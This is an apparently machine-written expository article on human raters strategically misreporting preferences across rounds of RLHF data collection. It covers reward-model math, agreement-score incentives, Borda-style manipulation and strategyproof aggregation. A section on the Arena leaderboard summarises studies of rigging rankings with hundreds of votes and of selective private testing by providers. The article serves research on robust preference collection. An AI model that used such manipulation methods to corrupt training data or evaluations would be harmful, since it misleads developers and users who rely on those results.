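# Strategic Misreporting When Raters See Interim Results in Multi-Round Preference Collection for AI Training

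## Collecting preferences in rounds, and the ways a summary can change an answer

Companies that build AI language models ask people to compare the models' outputs, then train the models on the answers. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), treats each answer as a report of what the rater prefers. A strategic misreport is an answer that differs from the rater's true preference, given to influence the final result. Political scientists know this behaviour from elections, where a voter who has seen a poll may abandon a favourite who has no chance. Raters could do something similar in AI training, because developers collect preferences in several rounds, and raters may learn between rounds how others have answered.

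### From a comparison to a trained model

Raters give their preferences by choosing between two texts. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how paid crowdworkers for the AI company Anthropic chatted with a model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, the company's raters wrote a prompt, chose between two responses, and then stated how much better the chosen one was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta gathered about 1.4 million such comparisons.

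Nobody can compare every output that a model will ever produce, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any output a score r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) traces to a statistical paper of 1952:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The predicted chance that a rater picks one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Suppose the reward model scores a long answer 0.85 above a short one. The predicted chance that a rater picks the long answer is then 1/(1 + e^(−0.85)), or about 70%. Equal scores would give 50%.

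Fitting works in the other direction, from choices to scores. For a single pair, if the model gives the long answer a 70% chance of being picked, each pick of the long answer widens the gap slightly, in proportion to the 30% chance the model gave the short one. Each pick of the short answer narrows it in proportion to 70%. These changes balance when 70% of the picks go to the long answer, so the fitted gap reflects how raters divided. If a third of the raters who prefer the short answer switched, the long answer's share would rise from 70% to 80%, and the gap from 0.85 to 1.39.

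In the last step, the developer trains the policy (the language model) to produce outputs that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. A shift in the raters' answers therefore affects the finished model through the scores. RLHF is now only one of several training stages, but Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the leading laboratories still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

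### Why collection runs in rounds

A reward model is reliable only on outputs that resemble the ones raters compared. As training changes how the policy writes, the old comparisons cover its outputs less and less well. *Llama 2* reports that Meta therefore collected comparisons in weekly batches and gathered new ones from its latest model before each round of tuning, producing five successive versions. Anthropic updated its models roughly weekly over about five weeks. To test whether the rounds themselves helped, Bai and colleagues trained two models on datasets of equal size, one containing only early comparisons and the other an even mixture of early and later ones. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture.

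Developers update the policy after each batch of answers, rather than after every answer, because updating a large model is expensive. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) therefore defines a round as updating the policy on everything collected so far, drawing a large batch of prompts, sampling two responses to each, and collecting a preference for each pair. Commercial contracts also deliver data in batches, and Lambert describes a typical one as having weekly deliveries for six weeks, with the first weeks used for calibration.

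Between rounds, the developer has a partial result. An interim summary is any information about that result that reaches raters before collection ends, and disclosure is letting it reach them, either deliberately or through a leak. The summary may be a published tally, a leaderboard of models, or a rater's own agreement score. It may also be the updated model itself, if a rater notices that its replies have grown longer and guesses why.

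### Four reasons for a changed answer

A rater who prefers short answers might pick the shorter reply in nearly every pair in the first round. Before the second round, she sees a notice that 70% of the other raters prefer the longer reply, and her answers change. *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online textbook from Stanford, uses the term "inversion problem" for the general difficulty that a choice need not reveal a preference. One cause it lists is that raters may answer strategically if they believe that certain patterns of answers bring better outcomes for them. There are at least three other explanations for the change in this rater's answers.

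She may have reread the longer replies after seeing the notice and learned that some contain a warning or a worked step she had skimmed past. If so, her new answers should favor the longer reply where the extra text is useful and still favor the shorter one where it is padding.

Or she may conform, shifting toward the majority's answer even though she found nothing new in the replies and expects no reward. Conformity should show up with both padded and useful replies, most often in pairs where she had been close to indifferent.

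Raters can also drift in the same way deliberately, to protect their pay or win approval. A rater who expects to lose work for disagreeing has reason to report the majority's preference even when she doesn't share it. Projects differ in how much they select raters for agreement. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that OpenAI, when it built InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, tended to turn away annotators who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic chose its workers mainly by the quality of their conversations and did not filter on agreement. This motive draws a rater toward the preferences of whoever scores her work. If researchers check her labels against their own, and she knows that they like short answers, learning what other raters chose should not change what she reports.

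A rater who wants the finished model to write short answers, however, learns from the notice that she is losing. Copying the majority would move the model further from what she wants, so she has a reason to push harder the other way. She can choose the short reply even in pairs where she thinks the long one is better, or claim a strong preference where she has a mild one. The effect of exaggeration depends on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many answers into one reward model. Meta's rule required a wider score gap when the rater had stated a stronger preference, so overstatement could increase her influence. Anthropic's rule discarded comparisons with the weakest stated preference and counted all others equally, so overstatement could help only by keeping a comparison from being discarded.

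A rater's incentive to misreport also depends on how much she can change the result. In a pool of thousands, one rater has very little influence. But Bai and colleagues found at one stage that roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of their data, an average of around 4% each. With that share, one determined rater could have more than a negligible effect, though this isn't evidence that any of them misreported.

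The direction in which a rater changes her answer helps identify her motive but doesn't prove it. If the outputs come in short, medium and long versions, the same rater may conclude that short has lost and report that she prefers medium to short, hoping to keep long from winning. This is a strategic misreport, but to an observer it looks just like drift towards the majority. It is safer to change one condition at a time and check whether she still behaves the same way in the second round. The predictions in the table follow from the definitions of the four motives, not from experiments.

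| Reason | Her answers after the notice | If nobody scores or sees her answers | If her answers will not enter training | If she hears that the 70% chose without reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Long, where the extra text helps | Change remains | Change remains | Change shrinks, unless she has checked the replies herself |
| Conformity | Long more often, whatever the content | Change remains | Change remains | Change may weaken |
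| Pay or approval | Long, if the scorer rewards agreement with the majority | Change disappears | Change remains while scoring continues | Change remains |
| Strategic misreport | Short more often than she believes, or a compromise | Change remains | Change disappears | Change remains if the 70% still count |

Real raters will have a mix of these motives, and a single rater will seldom give enough answers to tell them apart, so the tests work better on groups.

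### What a true preference is

A rater can misreport a preference only if she has a true one. Her true preference between two outputs is the one she would state, given what she knows at the time, if her answer had no effect on her pay, her standing or the trained model. If she learns something that changes her preference, her new answer is as true as the old one. An answer given for pay or to move the result is false if it differs from what she would otherwise have said. Conformity is harder to classify, because a rater whose view has drifted toward the majority's may be unable to say what she would have thought alone.

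Reward modelling commonly makes a stronger assumption, that every answer is a noisy sample of one fixed probability. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) question this in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They let the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula depend on the rater's state, so the reward model learns an average over whatever states occurred during collection. They are concerned with stress among annotators, and offer a hypothesis without data. The same algebra applies to summaries if the "state" is whether a rater has seen the notice. Suppose 70% choose long before the notice and 80% after it, and the developer pools two rounds of equal size. The reward model will fit 75%, which describes neither round. Collecting more answers does not help, because a notice that goes to everyone can push many answers the same way, and those shifts don't cancel as independent slips in both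 directions tend to.

Raters may have no settled preference at all about many of the things they rate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) starts from two old findings in behavioural science. People answer questions on which they have no opinion, and they form other opinions on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. The paper looks for both in two public datasets in which people gave scores on 100-point scales. In PRISM, the same rater had scored two near-identical exchanges in 683 cases, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (about 20%). One person rated a "Hello" and the model's stock greeting in reply at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, people judged how harmful requests were. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, the same rater's scores differed by more than 30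 points in 16.7% of cases.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 PRISM cases in which a rater had scored the same exchange inconsistently. They classed 25 as having no opinion behind them and 14 as opinions formed on the spot. Those proportions cover only inconsistent ratings and depend on the researchers' reading of each exchange, so they can't be used to estimate how many ratings in general have no opinion behind them. The PluriHarms figure comes from three pairs of requests. Both datasets also record scores, whereas most RLHF data record choices between two outputs, and the researchers concede that choices between clearly better and clearly worse responses probably rest on stable preferences. The result still matters for research on summaries, because some answers will change between rounds even when raters have seen no summary. A simple before-and-after comparison would attribute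 those changes to the summary, so studies need a comparison group that doesn't see one.

The finding also limits when strategic misreporting can occur, because a rater needs a view of her own and a stake in how the model turns out. A rater who forms her opinion of a greeting as she answers has no existing view to misreport, and a notice about the 70% is one more cue she uses to form it. The rater who dislikes long answers meets both conditions. We don't know how many raters in a paid workforce do, and the number probably varies with the subject.

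### When a changed answer is a loss

A summary that changes raters' answers may or may not make the data worse, depending on what the raters were there to do. Coyne distinguishes between raters as extensions of the designers, as sources of evidence, and as holders of authority.

Raters who act as extensions stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case, so the right answer is the one the designers would have given. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". On this view, the rater's motives hardly matter. Her switch to favoring long answers is a gain if the designers want long answers, even if she switched only to keep her job, and a loss if they want short ones, even if she was sincere.

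If raters supply evidence, whether a change caused by the tally is a loss depends on what the evidence is about. Some questions have a correct answer, such as whether a stated dose of a medicine is right. A rater who learns from the tally may be right more often, but her answer is no longer an independent check on the others, and the next round can seem to confirm an early mistake by the majority. Other questions concern what a community likes or finds offensive. For these, the 70 to 30 split is itself the finding, and Coyne recommends keeping the proportion in the data instead of recording only the winner. Any change the tally causes in a rater's answer is then a loss, even if the change is sincere, because the public whose taste she represents has not seen the tally.

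Raters with authority form what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature," a representative group whose decisions bind the developer because of who its members are. Legislators listen to one another and change their minds, so raters can reasonably learn from a summary. But they should not be rewarded for agreeing, because members of such a body should be free to differ. Strategic answers are harder to condemn outright, since elected legislators also vote tactically. The better objection is that influence is unequal, because only raters who have seen the tally can adjust their votes to it.

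Many projects never tell raters which role they hold. InstructGPT's instructions called for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and Coyne points out that this leaves a rater unsure whether to apply company policy, her own standards or the community's. A rater given such instructions could sensibly read the 70% as a hint about what the job is. For matters of style, including length, Coyne leans towards the extension role, because a company has a claim to decide how its own product talks. A developer who accepts that can simply tell raters what length it wants. It can't do the same for whether a model should take a stance in a political controversy, because Coyne assigns raters authority on that question. Raters are also more likely to care enough about the outcome there to slant their answers.

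## Where raters learn each other's preferences in AI training

Raters in AI training can learn what others prefer from the updated model, from agreement scores on labeling platforms, from public leaderboards, and from consultations in which members of the public help write a model's rules. Some of these channels show the interim result in numbers, while others give only indirect evidence of it. They also differ in whether the people who see the result care about the final outcome.

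### The updated model

In batch-wise RLHF, raters can learn about each other's preferences even if the developer never publishes an interim summary, because each new batch of outputs comes from a policy trained on earlier answers. A rater who notices that the replies have grown longer may guess that other raters have been rewarding length. The guess can be wrong, since a developer may also change the model's instructions or add training data from other sources between batches. A rater also sees only the replies she compares, so she will probably miss a small shift.

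The closest evidence on this channel comes from Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, who asked whether raters' beliefs about a model's abilities change the preferences they report. Their example is a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or by a longer road well away from it. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly should prefer the cliff road. A rater who thinks it drives badly should prefer the longer one, because a car that learns to imitate the cliff run may later go over the edge. Their model keeps the form of the Bradley-Terry formula but changes the score:

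P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(S(B) − S(A))))

Here α sets how consistently the rater follows the scores. S adds up how much better each action in a stretch of driving is than the car's usual behavior at that point, assuming the car then drives as the rater expects. Two raters with the same goals can therefore give opposite answers if they disagree about how well the car drives.

Dandekar and colleagues tested this on 259 people, randomly assigned to three groups. One group watched a video of a simulated car obeying traffic laws and safely overtaking a slower car. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one clip in each pair showing a faster style and the other a more cautious one. After removing participants who failed attention checks and making the groups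 equal in size, the researchers analyzed 46 people in each.

Participants who had seen the crashes favored cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). If there are no ties, a random member of the crash group would favor caution more than a random member of the safe group about 65.5% of the time. Neither video group differed significantly from the group that saw no video (p = 0.229 for the crash video and 0.847 for the safe one). The researchers excluded more than 40% of their recruits and counted only answers given with extremely high reported confidence, so the finding needs repeating on a fuller sample.

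Participants learned about the car's skill from the video, but nothing about other raters' tastes. The study therefore shows that a glimpse of a model's behavior can change raters' later answers, but it doesn't test whether raters infer from that behavior what others have rewarded. The participants weren't misreporting either, since their later answers reflected what they had learned about the car.

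Mistaken beliefs can still damage the trained policy. Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the damage for a simplified case, in which raters make no random errors and the policy follows every preference. If a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected return, where γ is the weight on a reward one step later relative to a reward now. With γ at 0.9, this limit is ten times the misjudgment. They also ran a simulation in a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares, varying how often the agent moved at random and how often an artificial rater believed it did. When the agent never moved at random, the policy's average return was 7.92 with a rater who knew this and 3.47 with a rater who thought it moved at random half the time. When the agent did move at random half the time, the average return was −7.36 with a rater who knew this and −8.45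 with a rater who thought it never did. But when the agent moved at random a tenth of the time, the rater who assumed it never did produced a better policy than the rater who knew the true rate.

Dandekar and colleagues therefore suggest that developers show raters representative samples of the current policy's behavior between rounds. They add that the samples may also show raters how their preferences influence what the policy learns. This second effect is a drawback for a developer worried about misreporting, because the samples that correct a rater's beliefs about the model's skill also reveal what earlier raters rewarded.

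Developers can also change raters' answers without changing what the raters want. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) deliberately steered raters toward the formula that a reward model assumes. Participants learned a delivery game in which a van loses points for every move, gains points for coins and earns 50 points for reaching its destination, then chose between pairs of short routes. The better route is the one with the higher score so far under the partial return formula, and the one that gives up less of the best score the van could have reached under the regret formula.

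| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift toward partial return | Shift toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the quantity beside each route | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Trained raters to use the quantity | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Gave the same training, then switched to a different game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, but small (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

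The tests compare individual answers, and in the smaller experiments each person gave about 50 of them, so the p-values overstate how confidently anyone can extend the results to other raters. The experiment in the first row is the largest and the closest to an interim summary. The researchers put a number next to each route, and participants' answers moved toward the number although they weren't told to use it. A tally of other raters' choices also puts a number next to an option, but it reports opinions, whereas the numbers in this game gave facts about the score.

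Training changed participants' answers even when they had doubts about the rule they had learned. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), participants who learned to pick the route with the higher score so far (the partial-return rule) rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on average, while those who learned the regret rule averaged 6.3. The partial-return group's answers fitted their formula more closely than the control group's did, but the reward functions learned from those answers performed comparatively poorly.

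Raters may have a stake in the updated model even if they never use it. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, found that people will give up a little money to shape an AI system. Their online participants played the ultimatum game, in which a partner proposes how to split $10 and the participant accepts or rejects the offer. If the participant rejects it, neither gets anything. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and did not tell the other 103 this. Participants in the training group rejected more of the unfair offers, those of $1 to $3 (p = 0.01), and treated fair offers no differently. In a second experiment, participants also rejected more unfair offers when the AI they were training would face only other people.

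By the definition of a true preference used here, those extra rejections look like strategic misreports, because similar people in the control group rejected less often when no AI was learning from them. But participants received only 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost them at most 15 cents. The training group also saw a picture of a webcam as a reminder, and some of the effect may come from feeling watched.

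Later work suggests a less calculating motive. Treiman, Ho and Kool's *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) reported the same kind of change across five studies. Participants kept it up even after learning that their decisions no longer trained anything, according to WashU's article on the work, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), by the same researchers, used a game in which accepting unfair offers would have brought participants the most money now and later. Participants rejected them anyway, which the researchers take as a sign of intuition about fairness. These studies show that some raters care about the model, but they don't show how raters would respond to a summary of others' choices, because participants never saw what others had chosen.

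### Agreement scores and pay

A labeling platform can compare each rater's answers with a reference set and use how closely they match to decide her bonus or whether she gets more work. The rater sees her score, typically after a batch. She has a stake in that score but may not care at all what the model learns.

A rater can learn different things from her agreement score, depending on whose answers hers are compared with. When OpenAI screened annotators for InstructGPT by their agreement with its researchers, a rater could learn from the outcome only how close her views were to the researchers'. If her answers are compared with those of other raters, the score is an interim summary of their preferences. With two options per question, a rater who learns that she matched the majority on 30% of questions can work out that the opposite answers would have matched on 70%.

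Suppose a platform pays a rater 10 cents whenever her choice matches another randomly chosen rater's. If a tally shows her that 70% of raters pick the longer reply, she can expect 7 cents for picking it and 3 cents for picking the shorter one, whichever she prefers, so the payment rule rewards copying the majority. Before she sees a tally, if she knows nothing about the other raters, her own preference may be her best clue to theirs, so she has much less reason to hide it.

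Excluding raters changes the data even if every rater is sincere. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer long replies and 30 prefer short ones. If the platform drops 10 of the 30 for low agreement, the share preferring long replies rises from 70% to 78% in the next round, even though nobody has changed their mind. A developer comparing the two rounds could mistake this rise for conformity or learning unless they follow the same raters through both.

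On commercial projects, the platform and the client's instructions determine whether raters see an agreement score between batches. Companies seldom publish those instructions, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a dataset contains answers from raters who were trying to match one another.

### Public leaderboards

Leaderboards show their running results publicly. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the votes into a score for each model. It collects votes continuously, so every ranking it publishes is an interim summary that later voters can read before voting. Arena now displays each model's score, its rank and the range of ranks it could plausibly hold.

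Arena also shows voters the two models' names immediately after each vote, and it counts only votes cast while the names were hidden. In the data that LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* covers, about 70% of votes were the first in their session, and one session had at least 118 votes. The other 30% or so came from people who had probably just seen the names behind an earlier pair. The models are drawn anew for each vote, but frequent visitors have many chances to learn how particular models write.

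Arena's voters also act as raters for AI training. Arena's *How It Works* says the company shares some of their feedback with developers to help them build better models. Most visitors presumably just want a good answer to their prompt, but some have more at stake, such as a developer's employees or investors, or users loyal to one model.

Two research teams have examined how easily someone could deliberately corrupt the ranking. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that hiding the names protects the ranking less than it appears to. They could change the ranking with roughly a thousand votes in an offline copy of the site without bot protection or other defenses. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that hundreds of votes were enough in tests on about 1.7 million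 historical votes covering 129 models. Neither team interfered with the live ranking or estimated how often anyone has manipulated it.

Such an attacker needs no opinion of the replies and gains influence by casting many votes. A rater who misreports her preferences has read both replies and formed an opinion, but she favors a model she recognizes, perhaps because she has seen it falling in the ranking. Limits on the number of votes help against the attacker but do little about the rater, whose votes look like anyone else's. The two attack studies don't measure this kind of misreporting, so they can't show how common it is.

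A leaderboard can also mislead when every vote is sincere, if the companies being ranked see results early and choose which ones to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 2 million Arena comparisons covering 243 models from 42 providers and found that Arena had let a few providers test many versions privately and withdraw the ones that scored badly. Meta tested 27 private versions leading up to the Llama 4 release. Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good that version is. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the top score would be about 10 points too high on average.

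Private testing also gave some companies more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. To measure the data's effect, they trained models with different shares of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of prompts in the style of Arena's. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which submits models to Arena, and they disclose this.

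Arena's operators rejected the study's conclusions. The Decoder quotes them as saying that the rankings "reflect millions of fresh, real human preferences" and reports that they defended pre-release testing as legitimate. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* argues that the bias from selecting the best-scoring model fades quickly as new votes arrive. New votes do correct an inflated score over time, but a developer can get most of the publicity from a high rank on launch day.

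Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its policy of April 30, 2026 (*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*), a model tested anonymously carries a preliminary score until it receives enough new votes after its release. Arena also keeps a public list of the models it has retired. A provider that wants its model listed before public release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model it tested. That rule addresses a dispute over Llama 4, in which Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customized to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

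Arena did not adopt Singh and colleagues' strongest recommendations, which were to ban providers from withdrawing scores and to set a fixed limit on private versions. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows providers to test several versions and to withdraw an unreleased model during testing. But once Arena begins testing a public model, the provider cannot stop the test or suppress the score.

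Both versions of the policy deal with model providers and contain no rules about fraudulent votes. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Arena already used bot protection, limits on voting rates and detection of malicious users, and that it was adding logins and a test to tell people from bots. It is unclear from the policy whether those additions are now in place. TTS Arena, a smaller leaderboard for speech models, explicitly requires in *Voting* that voters sign in with an account at least 30 days old and listen to enough of both clips before choosing. Like Arena, TTS Arena reveals the models' names after the vote.

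### Public input on a model's rules

Consultations on how a model should behave ask participants directly for their views on its rules, which gives those participants a clearer stake than most crowdworkers have. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI chatbot should follow. The exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, ran on Polis, a website where participants agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can submit their own for others to vote on. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a written list of principles, called a constitution, and trained a model on it.

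Voting ran continuously rather than in rounds, but participants could still learn about each other while it was open. Late arrivals could read proposals that earlier participants had written. Polis shows voters each statement without its tally, so they learn that somebody holds a view but not how many share it. Organizers can also turn on a live map that sorts participants into opinion groups and shows where they agree. The map gives late voters a summary that the first voters could not have seen.

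The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024, works in rounds. Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements meant to represent the whole group's views, the members rank the drafts, and a voting rule determines the winner. Each member then reads the winning statement and writes a critique. The model uses the opinions and critiques to write revised drafts, which the members also rank. The researchers used rankings of this kind to train a reward model that predicts which drafts each member will favor.

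The first winning statement is an interim summary in prose, shown to the same people who will rank the next drafts. In the DeepMind study, participants in Britain preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and opinions within the groups moved closer together. The members may have learned from one another's arguments or just drifted toward the group's statement. A member who disliked the first statement had a reason to overstate her critique, since a stronger complaint might bring the revision closer to her view.

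## Why a false preference report can pay before anything is disclosed

A rater can gain from a false answer without seeing any interim summary. She needs a stake in the final result and a rough idea of what others will say, and the aggregation rule must respond to exaggeration. Raters may therefore misreport as early as the first round.

### Averages and medians

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three raters score a response from 0 to 10. One rater thinks the response deserves a 3 and suspects the other two will each give it a 6. If she reports 3, the average is 5. If she reports 0, the average drops to 4, closer to the 3 she thinks it deserves. The median is 6 either way.

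She can benefit from misreporting without knowing the other scores. The average will be 3 if she reports 9 minus the sum of the other two. If she can only guess that sum, she should report 9 minus her guess to minimize the average's expected squared distance from 3. A rater who expects the others to average 4 should therefore report 1, and one who expects 4.5 or more should report 0. An honest report of 3 is her best choice only if she expects the others to average exactly 3.

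Her guess about the other scores may be wrong. If both of the others give the response a 2, reporting 0 instead of her true score lowers the average from 2.33 to 1.33, further from what she wants. With a summary of the other scores, she would avoid this risk and know how far to exaggerate, but she has a reason to exaggerate even without one because the scores are averaged.

A rater has no such reason to misreport when scores are combined by taking the median. If she reports honestly and the median is above her ideal score, lowering her report does nothing, because she is already below the middle, and raising it either leaves the median unchanged or pushes it further up. The reverse holds if the median is below her ideal. If her own score is the median, any change she makes either leaves the median unchanged or moves it away from her ideal. Honesty is therefore at least as good for her as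 any lie, whatever the other raters report, which makes the median strategyproof. Seeing the other scores might lead her to learn or conform, but she still couldn't gain by lying.

This argument works when raters score on a single scale and always prefer a result closer to their ideal. But the median is 6 whether the scores are 0, 6 and 6 or 5, 6 and 6, so a sincere strong objection has no more effect than a fake one.

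Without such limits on what people may prefer, voters can sometimes gain by casting a false ballot. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows this for every voting rule that picks one winner without using chance and can elect any of at least three candidates, unless the rule simply follows one voter. Conitzer and colleagues add that voters may have less incentive to manipulate if they know little about each other's preferences or about the rule, but that organizers often can't guarantee such ignorance.

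### Why pooled comparisons work like a Borda count

A rater who only chooses between two outputs cannot lower an output's average score, but her choices are still combined into a similar measure. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to many people's pooled choices ranks outputs by their Borda count. In an election, the Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. With pairwise choices, the equivalent is the average chance that a rater prefers an output to one of its rivals.

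The proof extends the balance that fixes the gap between two scores. With several outputs, the scores settle when the wins that the model predicts for each output a, summed over every rival b, match its wins in the data:

sum over b of 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))) = sum over b of P(a rater prefers a to b)

If two outputs have different scores, the one with the higher score has a better predicted chance of beating any third output, and a better than even chance of beating the other, so its sum on the left is larger. Its sum on the right must be larger too, so outputs with higher scores won more often.

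The mathematician Ernst Zermelo found this identity first, and Bradley and Terry later found it independently, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). These earlier versions assumed that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't need that assumption, so their result covers raters who disagree with each other. They assume unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the outputs, and a reward model that can give each output any score. Real reward models generalize from a limited set of comparisons, so they match the Borda count only approximately.

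Conitzer and colleagues use a set of rankings to show that different voting rules can produce different results, but the same rankings also show why the Borda count can give voters a reason to lie. Here the 23 voters are raters, and A, B and C are three possible outputs.

| Raters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

If every rater is honest, C gets 25 points, B gets 24 and A gets 20. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the raters' choices on all three pairs gives C a score of about 0.12, B about 0.06 and A about −0.17. A policy trained to maximize this score would produce C.

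The nine raters who like B best already choose it in every pair where it appears, so they can't give it more points. But they can choose A over C even though they prefer C. Each rater who does this moves one point from C to A.

| How many of the nine lie | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 24 | 25 | C |
| 1 | 21 | 24 | 24 | B and C tie |
| 2 | 22 | 24 | 23 | B |
| 3 | 23 | 24 | 22 | B |
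| 4 | 24 | 24 | 21 | A and B tie |
| 5 | 25 | 24 | 20 | A |
| 9 | 29 | 24 | 16 | A |

If two or three of these raters lie, they get their favorite, but if five or more do, they get the output they like least. A rater deciding alone has to guess how close the race is and how many others will lie too, and a published shortlist would remove some of that guesswork. The lie is also hard to catch, because it concerns a pair that doesn't include the output she is trying to promote.

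Siththaranjan and colleagues infer the incentive from known results about the Borda count in voting theory; they did not observe raters acting on it. They also show why some raters might feel justified in lying. Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college, trained on feedback from customers who mostly come from high-income families. Most of these customers would slightly prefer not to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, while a minority badly needs it. Every choice counts equally, however much the rater needs the information, so training removes it. A low-income student can't convey how much she needs it by answering honestly. She could help responses that include it by falsely voting against their closest rivals in other pairs. In this case, her lie might make the model better for students as a whole.

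*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that collecting preference data is a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people who will respond strategically. Developers would have to choose the incentives, the sampling and the aggregation rule together.

### How much damage one rater can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed analysis of this kind. In its model, each of k raters receives a fixed set of n comparisons before training begins. Raters see no results, and their answers don't affect which comparisons they get. A rater's reward for an output is a weighted sum of the output's known features, and she may answer as if her weights were different. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across raters.

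Their smallest example has two raters and two features, such as brevity and caution. The first rater values only brevity and the second only caution. Output a scores 1/2 on both features, while output b scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on caution. The two raters' rewards add up to 1 for a and 3/4 for b, so a developer who maximizes the total picks a, and the first rater gets 1/2.

Suppose the first rater, who doesn't care about caution, now answers as if she disliked it as much as she likes brevity. According to her answers, a is worth nothing to her, so its total falls to 1/2. The developer picks b, and she gets 3/4, which is more than she would get by answering truthfully.

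The example shows that a rater can gain by misreporting under Pessimistic Social Welfare, an existing method designed to maximize total reward across raters. Nearly the same example shows this for MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to protect the worst-off rater. If the second rater values both features equally, honest answers again lead to a. But if the first rater claims to get nothing from a, she appears to be the worst off, and the method switches to b.

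A single rater can also do far more damage than this. Suppose all raters but one mildly prefer a feature that output a has in abundance. The remaining rater wants a second feature, of which output b has only a trace. Output b also has a lot of a third feature that nobody cares about, and she answers as if she cared about it as strongly as possible. Her false report narrowly outweighs the others' combined preferences, so the developer picks b. She gets a trace of what she wanted, while the others lose nearly all of what a would have given them. Because that trace can be as small as one likes, Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that one strategic rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad.

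That case depends on everyone else having mild preferences, and on the developer inferring how strongly each rater feels. In the Bradley-Terry model, raters with stronger preferences choose more consistently. Someone with a mild preference might pick her favorite 60% of the time, while someone with a strong one picks it nearly always. A rater can therefore exaggerate a mild preference by always picking her favorite. Meta's four-step scale lets her exaggerate more directly.

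### What a strategyproof rule costs

A developer could respond by requiring a strategyproof rule, but Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k raters achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward.

The proof turns an election into a training problem in which each candidate is an output. A voter values her favorite at 1, her second choice at slightly less than 1, and every other candidate at almost 0. If a training method were strategyproof on such problems, it would also be a strategyproof voting rule. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, it would have to follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two candidates.

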